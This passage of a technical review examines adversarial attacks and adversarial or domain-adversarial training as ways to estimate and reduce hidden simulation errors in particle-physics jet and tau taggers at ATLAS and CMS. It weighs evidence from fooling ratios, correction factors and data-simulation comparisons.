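Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, object that MiniFool can shift a feature in the same direction in every collision, which would show up in the histograms. They argue that realistic errors should scatter evenly around zero. Their adversary can change each feature by at most three times its uncertainty, and its objective penalises both changes to the histograms and large changes to individual features. The uncertainty was 0.1% for direction and 2% for momentum, so a jet with a momentum of 100 GeV could have it changed by at most 6 GeV.

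With these limits, only 2 to 3% of predictions changed. The table shows how much of the signal each classifier kept when it rejected as much background as a set of simple cuts, such as requiring two jets above certain momenta.

| Task | Network | Network, altered data | Simple cuts | Simple cuts, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W-boson pairs | 60.0% | 58.0% | 39.4% | 39.4% |
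| Quark jets or gluon jets | 79.4% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Large or small missing energy | 49.0% | 48.0% | 40.5% | 40.1% |

The networks lost one or two percentage points and still kept far more signal than the cuts. Flek, Jungs and colleagues conclude that networks are more sensitive than cuts to hidden errors. But they designed the alterations to fool the networks, not the cuts. An adversary aimed at a cut with a 60 GeV threshold could move a jet from 61 to 59 GeV. For quark and gluon jets, the difference between the networks' loss and the cuts' loss is also within the reported errors.

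A second network, trained as a check to tell altered top-quark collisions from unaltered ones, had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing. The two samples must still differ slightly in a way this network didn't learn. If the attack had left the distributions of both signal and background unchanged, every classifier would do equally well on altered and unaltered collisions.

Training on a mixture of ordinary and altered data removed the gap. For top-quark collisions, the retrained network kept 60.3% of the ordinary signal and 61.4% of the altered signal. The altered test data came from the attack on the original network, so this result doesn't show how well the retrained network would handle a new attack.

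### How much the limits matter

The fooling ratio changed from 89% to between 2 and 3% as the limits became tighter, although the studies used different tasks and networks.

| Limits on the adversary | Task | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Histograms and correlations of the whole dataset | Higgs | 89% |
| Histograms and correlations of the whole dataset | Top-quark or W-boson jets | 67.5% |
| Histograms and correlations of the control region only | Higgs | Nearly 80% |
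| Histograms, and at most three uncertainties per feature | Three tasks | 2–3% |

A fooling ratio therefore means very little without its limits. Which limits best fit the real errors is also open to dispute. For example, requiring errors to scatter evenly around zero excludes the common error of a slightly wrong energy calibration. That error shifts every energy in the data in the same direction.

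The ATLAS Collaboration (2024), in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, studied this kind of error in another experiment at the LHC. It altered simulated jets to reflect known sources of error, without using an adversary, and measured the effect on six classifiers that recognise jets from top quarks. The largest error from the calorimeter, which measures energy, was a shift of the energy scale.

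Errors in the physics model mattered more than errors in the detector. In most cases, the largest errors came from the parton shower and hadronisation, the stages in which a quark or gluon turns into a spray of particles. To estimate them, the physicists compared simulation programs that model these stages differently. Limits based only on each feature's measurement uncertainty miss these errors unless they are equally small. Nachman and Shimmin's adversary also missed some of them, because it could not split a particle in two or add new ones.

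### Is the fooling ratio an upper bound?

Bechtle and colleagues propose using the fooling ratio to estimate an upper bound on a classifier's hidden error. Under their rule, physicists need not add any uncertainty if the ratio that remains after the detector is applied is no larger than the known physical uncertainties and the detector flags real and simulated data equally often. Otherwise, they should look for a physical cause and consider adding an uncertainty if they find none.

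The ratio is an upper bound only if the limits allow the real error and the search finds nearly the worst change within them. Suppose the worst permitted change would alter 8% of predictions and the real error alters 5%. A search that finds only a change altering 3% would make the classifier look safer than it is. Nachman and Shimmin said their own attack gives only "a lower bound for the upper bound" for the same reason. Proving an upper bound would require a certificate.

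These searches probably do not find the worst case. CONSERVAttack uses the loss only to choose a direction, then makes the least noticeable change rather than the most harmful one. In the 2026 study of measured uncertainties, a different attack objective increased the top-quark signal lost from 2.0 to 2.8 points, although the difference is within the statistical error. The low ratios after retraining and detection are the weakest evidence, because the attacks had not been adapted to either defence. An attack designed to evade the detector as well could search for changes that fool both networks.

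Real simulation errors can also fall outside the limits set on the adversary. In *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026), physicists reanalysed old data from ALEPH, an experiment at the collider that preceded the LHC. The simulation got several variables visibly wrong, including the number of photons and neutral hadrons per jet. An adversary that has to preserve histograms would never produce this error. The classifier's scores for bottom-quark and charm-quark jets hardly changed, but its score for strange-quark jets was affected more, because the faulty variables matter mainly for that score. The physicists could see the error and correct for it.

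### Nature does not know the network

An adversary uses the classifier to choose changes that fool it, but simulation errors are not chosen this way. When a network has many inputs, a random error in them usually does much less harm than the worst error of the same size, as in the earlier linear examples. A fooling ratio can therefore be far too pessimistic, even if every change is within its uncertainty.

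Attacks that transfer between networks weaken this objection a little. The attacks in Bechtle and colleagues' defence experiments came mostly from other networks and still fooled the undefended ones about 70% of the time, so they didn't depend on one network's exact weights. But those other networks had the same design and training data, and an optimiser still had to search for the attacks. Flek, Jungs and colleagues describe their result as an "envelope" of possible effects rather than a guaranteed bias in nature. They expect such effects to be small in practice, ideally smaller than the uncertainties that physicists already include.

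A wrong energy scale or a wrong model of hadronisation affects many inputs together, so physical errors are not random either. The changes tested in the ATLAS study follow the likely causes of error. The most powerful classifiers generally had the largest uncertainties. When keeping half the signal, the best one, ParticleNet, let through about one background jet in 156, compared with one in 24 for a simpler design called an energy flow network. But ParticleNet was much more sensitive to errors in the physics model. An image network, ResNet 50, was the exception, with large uncertainties and poor performance.

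The ATLAS physicists also compared their estimate with real data. They had measured how often one classifier, which used 15 high-level quantities, recognised real top-quark jets. The difference from simulation was within their estimated maximum at every momentum they checked, from 350 to 1,000 GeV. The comparison did not include the low-level classifiers, which are the main reason for worrying about hidden errors.

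## Collider data: taggers trained on distorted simulation

Physicists at the CMS experiment have moved adversarial training from simulation studies into regular use. They use it to protect taggers, classifiers that identify the particle that started a jet, against errors in the simulation they learn from. *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (Seidel, 2026) lists two such taggers in use in Run 3, the LHC data-taking period that began in 2022. UParT recognises jets from bottom, charm and other quarks, and CMS trained it on deliberately distorted jets. DeepTau 2.5 recognises tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron, and CMS trained it with an adversary that compares simulation with real data.

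### Measuring the gap between simulation and data

Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, describes how CMS corrects a tagger after training. Physicists select collisions rich in one type of jet, such as top-quark pairs for bottom jets. They measure the share of these jets that the tagger accepts, called its efficiency, and compute a correction factor:

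$$\text{correction factor} = \frac{\text{efficiency in data}}{\text{efficiency in simulation}}.$$

If a tagger accepts 70% of bottom jets in simulation and 66.5% in data, the scale factor is 0.95. Physicists use this factor to adjust the simulated collisions in their analyses.

Robust training aims to bring these factors closer to 1, but the efficiency in data matters too. A tagger with an efficiency of 73% in simulation and a factor of 0.82 accepts 60% of real bottom jets. A tagger with an efficiency of 65% and a factor of 0.98 accepts about 64%, so it is better if both accept the same number of other jets.

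### Training on gradient-sign distortions

Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, used a public set of about 11.5 million simulated jets, each described by 184 numbers. Their network sorted jets into bottom, charm and light, where light jets come from lighter quarks or gluons. During adversarial training, they replaced each batch of inputs $x$ with

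$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell),$$

where each input has a standard deviation of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This is a single step of the gradient-ascent loop, and the network never trained on the original inputs.

The training distortions had no other size limit. The test attacks were stronger, with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.05, but could not change an input by more than 25% of its value. For an input with a standard deviation of 100 before rescaling, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows a change of 5, but the 25% limit allows a value of 10 to change by only 2.5. Whole-number inputs, such as the number of tracks, and placeholders for missing values stayed fixed. The distortions changed the histograms by no more than the 10 to 20% by which simulation and data typically disagree.

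The attack at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ cut the ordinarily trained network's efficiency for bottom jets from 73% to 60%, at a threshold that lets through 1% of light jets. A simulation error with the same effect would need a correction factor of 0.82. The network also became more vulnerable as training improved its accuracy on unaltered jets, in line with Nachman and Shimmin's observation about early stopping.

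Adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered jets. The ordinarily trained and adversarially trained networks both had an AUROC of 0.946 for separating bottom from light jets. For separating charm from light jets, the AUROC was 0.759 with ordinary training and 0.757 with adversarial training. An attack designed separately for each network reduced the charm-versus-light AUROC by about 21% with ordinary training and 8.2% with adversarial training.

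Two further tests were closer to real simulation errors because their distortions did not depend on the network. In one, Stein and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, and the adversarially trained network lost about half as much AUROC as the ordinary one. In the other, they shifted the inputs all up or all down by 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, with larger shifts for inputs on which published CMS and ATLAS comparisons showed more disagreement between data and simulation. The adversarially trained network again did better, but by less than under the gradient attack. All the test jets came from the same simulation, so these results do not show how either network would perform on real collisions.

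### Flatter loss around each jet

Stein (2023), in *Improving robustness of jet tagging algorithms with adversarial training*, looked for the reason in the shape of the loss. Stein varied two features of one simulated jet, its momentum and its direction relative to the beam, over a grid of 250,000 combinations within half a standard deviation of the original values. With ordinary training, the loss changed with both features. With adversarial training, the loss was flatter and hardly depended on the direction, but it was generally higher.

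This explanation fits a pattern in the 2022 attacks. Bottom jets tend to contain tracks that start some way from the collision point, and one input measures that displacement. The attack on the ordinary network shifted this input towards typical bottom-jet values for light jets and away from those values for bottom jets. The attack on the adversarially trained network shifted it about equally often in either direction, as expected if the loss did not clearly rise in one direction. However, a map of one jet and two features is only an illustration, and neither feature helps much in identifying the type of jet.

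Stein also proposed an attack that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. The sign rule changes every input by the same amount, however little that input matters. If the gradient is $(3, 0.04)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the sign rule moves the inputs by $(0.05, 0.05)$, while Stein's attack moves them by about $(0.05, 0.0007)$. The second move keeps the gradient's direction, and with it the relative importance of the inputs. Stein expected distortions of this kind to be harder to notice in histograms and to take better account of relations between features. A second proposal was to add a term to the training loss that penalises the largest relative rise in loss near each jet.

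### The training rule behind UParT

Stein summarises a 2022 CMS note, DP-2022/049, which extended the sign-based training to a more complex tagger with convolutional and recurrent layers. Its main finding was that robustness to attacks went together with better agreement between data and simulation, especially for light jets.

De Moor (2024), in *Deep Learning for Jet Algorithm*, reports two problems with the sign rule in larger networks. In DeepJet, a CMS tagger from the previous data-taking period, it lowered accuracy on unaltered simulation, which it had not done in the simpler network. Particle Transformer, a newer and larger design, overfitted badly and lost accuracy even on ordinary jets, and changing the attack size or learning rate did not help. A stronger attack with many steps was too slow, since training with six steps would have taken about a week, compared with about a day for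 ordinary training.

De Moor therefore used one step along the normalised gradient,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x \ell}{|\nabla_x \ell|},$$

and changed the loss. Half the updates in each pass through the data use the ordinary loss on unaltered jets. The other half use

$$-\log f_y(x_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big),$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class probabilities, $f_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\lambda = 1$. The first term rewards correct answers on distorted jets, and the second penalises any change in the prediction. In a two-class example, suppose the distortion lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.7. The first term is then 0.36 and the second 0.12.

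An earlier version of the attack also multiplied each input's change by that input's spread in the training data. Particle Transformer networks trained with either version were as accurate on unaltered jets as one trained normally, and more robust to three kinds of attack. Training without the multiplication gave more robustness overall. For charged particles, it cut the average size of the input gradient from 0.059 to 0.006.

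Small gradients can also make a network look robust because the attack can't find the distortions that would do the most damage. To rule this out, De Moor applied distortions made for the ordinary network to the robust ones. These did less damage than distortions made for the robust networks themselves, so a failed attack did not explain the robustness.

De Moor chose the budget by searching for the largest $\varepsilon$ that left accuracy on unaltered simulation intact, not by measuring simulation errors. That value was 0.002 for the simpler version. This explains why the method does not reduce accuracy, but the distortions may be smaller than the real errors. De Moor suggests matching the distortions to the known errors in the most important inputs.

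### Results on simulated and real jets

CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares five taggers on simulated collisions. RobustParT was the first CMS tagger to combine Particle Transformer with adversarial training, and UParT followed it. The table gives the share of bottom jets each tagger accepts at thresholds that let through a fixed share of charm and light jets.

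| Tagger | Adversarial training | 10% let through | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | No | 93.6% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| ParticleNet | No | 95.2% | 85.8% | 70.6% | 51.2% |
| RobustParT | Yes | 90.9% | 81.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| UParT, version 1 | Yes | 95.1% | 85.4% | 71.8% | 56.5% |
| UParT, version 2 | Yes | 95.5% | 85.9% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

RobustParT accepted fewer bottom jets than the older DeepJet at the two loosest thresholds and more at the two strictest. Version 2 of UParT did better than version 1 at every threshold, but CMS had raised the number of parameters from 2 million to 5.7 million and doubled the training set to 70 million jets. Adversarial training cannot explain the improvement, because both versions used it.

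De Moor reports that, in the first results on real collisions, RobustParT's correction factors were not significantly better than those of ParticleNet, which CMS trained without an attack. The gain in robustness may have been too small compared with the actual simulation errors. RobustParT also used the earlier version of the attack in a setup that De Moor calls suboptimal.

The results for UParT are more encouraging. De Moor trained two copies under the same conditions, one with the attack and one without, and applied them to collisions from 2022 that contained an electron, a muon and jets. Before any correction, the adversarially trained copy's score distributions agreed better with simulation, at both low scores and the high scores typical of bottom jets.

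Only the training method differs in this comparison, so it is better evidence than the comparison between RobustParT and ParticleNet. But it is preliminary, covers one selection of collisions and relies on plots rather than correction factors. De Moor expected the later calibration of UParT to show how much the extra robustness helped.

### An adversary that compares simulation with data

DeepTau 2.5 uses domain-adversarial training. The adversary is a discriminator, a second classifier trained to distinguish simulated examples from real ones. The main network learns to identify particles while making the discriminator's task as hard as possible. The adversary does not choose a shift, and the method needs no uncertainty set or budget because real data show how the two distributions differ.

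The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*, explains why the older version of its tau tagger, 2.1, needed domain adaptation. About 65% of tau leptons decay into hadrons and a neutrino, and these decays look much like ordinary narrow jets. Version 2.1 was trained only on simulation, and its scores on simulated and real data differed most at the high end, where the sample of real taus is purest. Dropping the badly simulated inputs would have reduced accuracy, and the errors involved many inputs together, so physicists could not easily trace or correct them.

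Training had two stages.

1. The network learned to separate taus from other jets, electrons and muons, using about 100 million simulated candidates.
2. CMS added the discriminator and continued training, now also with a mixture of real collisions from 2018 and simulated ones. The selection favoured Z bosons that decay to two taus, one of which produces a muon and the other hadrons. According to simulation, 76% of the selected candidates were real taus.

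The layers that both tasks share follow the combined gradient

$$G = k_1\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial w} - k_2\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial w},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss for identifying particles, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the discriminator's loss, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 10$. The minus sign reverses the discriminator's gradient, so the shared layers move away from features that separate simulation from data. If the two gradients for a weight are 0.5 and 0.04, then $G$ is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and the weight changes much less than the tagging task alone would require.

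In the highest-score bin, the second stage cut the disagreement between data and simulation from 17.4% to 0.9%. This was on the 2018 data used for training, so some of the improvement was to be expected. The main measurement of DeepTau's correction factors also uses the same type of Z decay. Data from 2022 are a better test because the collision energy was higher and more collisions overlapped. The agreement improved there too, but clear differences remained. CMS expects retraining with newer data to reduce them.

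At high momentum and strict thresholds, version 2.5 was slightly worse than 2.1 at rejecting electrons and muons. The CMS Collaboration suspects that the second stage removed useful combinations of features because they are poorly simulated.

### When simulation and data should differ

A discriminator cannot distinguish a simulation error from a real difference in what physicists want to measure. Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, studied this problem with a toy model of an air shower, the cascade of particles that a cosmic ray produces in the atmosphere. A network estimated each shower's energy from nine detector stations. Kharuk changed the simulated "data" in known ways and measured the Wasserstein distance between the estimated and true energy distributions. The lowest distance any method could reach was about 0.003.

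| Difference between training simulation and "data" | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the detector pulses | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal falls with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy distribution only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Fall with distance and energy distribution | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

Domain-adversarial training worked well when the energy distributions matched, even if the simulated physics was wrong. When only the energy distributions differed, it biased the estimates towards the simulated distribution, although the energy labels of the training showers limited this bias. When both the physics and the energy distribution differed, the labels no longer limited the bias, and the error was as large as with no adaptation, but in the opposite direction.

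Kharuk reweights the simulated events that the discriminator receives until their estimated energy distribution matches that of the data. If 20% of the data and 10% of the simulated events fall in an energy bin, each simulated event there counts twice. The discriminator can then no longer use the energy distribution to tell simulation from data. Reweighting limited the error where the standard method failed, but the standard method was better in a narrow range where the two distributions were already close. The weights come from the network's own estimates, so errors in those estimates can affect the weights.

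In the toy model, the discriminator's loss settled at $\log 2$, the value for pure guessing, whether or not the adaptation had worked, so it cannot be used to detect failure. Kharuk instead picks the settings at which networks with different random starting weights agree best. In every case tested, the resulting error was within 25% of the lowest found by a search using true labels.

A similar problem could arise for DeepTau. Suppose the selected simulated sample contains 76% real taus but the sample of real data contains only 70%. A perfect tagger would then give high scores to a larger share of the simulated candidates, and the discriminator could use that difference to tell simulation from data. The reversed gradient would push the network to hide this correct difference. Kharuk's results suggest that training on labelled simulation would counteract this push, but less reliably if the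 simulated physics is also wrong.

Training on distorted jets avoids this risk because it uses no real data, but its designers have to guess the direction and size of the simulation's errors. Domain-adversarial training learns both from real data, but only for the particles and conditions in its control region. To use it for bottom, charm and light jets, physicists would need real samples that are rich in each type. De Moor suggests domain-adversarial training if adversarial attacks fail to improve the agreement with data.

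### Differences between theory models

Other physicists doubt that robustness to small distortions covers errors in the theory behind the simulation. According to Stein, *Uncertainty-aware machine learning for high energy physics* (Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson, 2021) and *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* (Butter and colleagues, 2022) both argue that adversarial training does not capture uncertainties in the theory. The second paper stresses that these methods can hardly handle differences between simulation programs.

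The details of the attacks support this objection. Programs that model the parton shower and hadronisation differently can produce jets with different numbers and kinds of particles, and in the ATLAS study such differences usually caused the largest errors. Stein and colleagues' attack could not add a track to a jet, and Nachman and Shimmin's adversary could not add a particle.

Stein replies that adversarial training should target the errors that smoother networks can reduce, and suggests that such errors may dominate in the control regions where the 2022 CMS note found better agreement. De Moor concedes more to the critics, writing that no adversarial attack can capture an error that changes what a jet is made of, so taggers will still need correction factors. Stein's reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim without answering the objection. A smoother network might still happen to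 be less sensitive to differences between theory models. Physicists could test this by training two copies of a tagger on jets from one simulation program, one with the attack and one without, and comparing how much performance each loses on jets from another program.

Domain-adversarial training can correct some theory errors, because real collisions contain the true hadronisation. But it can correct only the errors that appear in the control region, and it does not separate them from detector errors.

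### Comparing taggers that differ in several ways

In *Advancements in Tau Reconstruction and Identification with the CMS experiment*, Mastrapasqua compares DeepTau 2.5, ParticleNet and UParT on real collisions from 2024. Before full calibration, the visible mass of the muon and tau candidate agreed best with simulation when DeepTau made the selection. Mastrapasqua attributes this to domain-adversarial training. If that is right, training to match real data helped more with taus than training on distorted jets did.

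But the three taggers also differ in design and training data, and DeepTau considers only candidates that an older algorithm has already reconstructed as taus, while the other two consider every jet. In simulation, at the medium threshold, DeepTau accepted 30.5% of the ordinary jets that at least one of the three mistook for a tau, and UParT accepted 72.4%. For real taus, the shares were 68.5% and 87.2%. Mastrapasqua adjusted the 2024 selections to give equal numbers of real taus from Z decays, but the amount and type of background still differed. A sample with less background depends less on how well the simulation describes that background, so DeepTau's agreement could come partly from its stricter choice of candidates.

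The comparison of RobustParT with ParticleNet has a similar problem, but there the mixture of changes could hide a benefit. Particle Transformer may be more sensitive to simulation errors than ParticleNet, as the more powerful taggers in the ATLAS study generally were. If so, adversarial training could have removed the extra sensitivity and still left the correction factors no better than ParticleNet's.

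Comparing whole taggers helps a physicist choose the one with the best combination of efficiency and agreement with real data, but it cannot show how much adversarial training contributed. Comparing the two copies of UParT, or DeepTau before and after its second training stage, comes much closer to isolating that contribution. Agreement with real data improved in both cases, though for DeepTau the clearest gain was on the data used in training. Stronger evidence would come from training several copies with and without adversarial training, using different random starting weights, and measuring the correction factors for each type of jet on collisions recorded in a later year.
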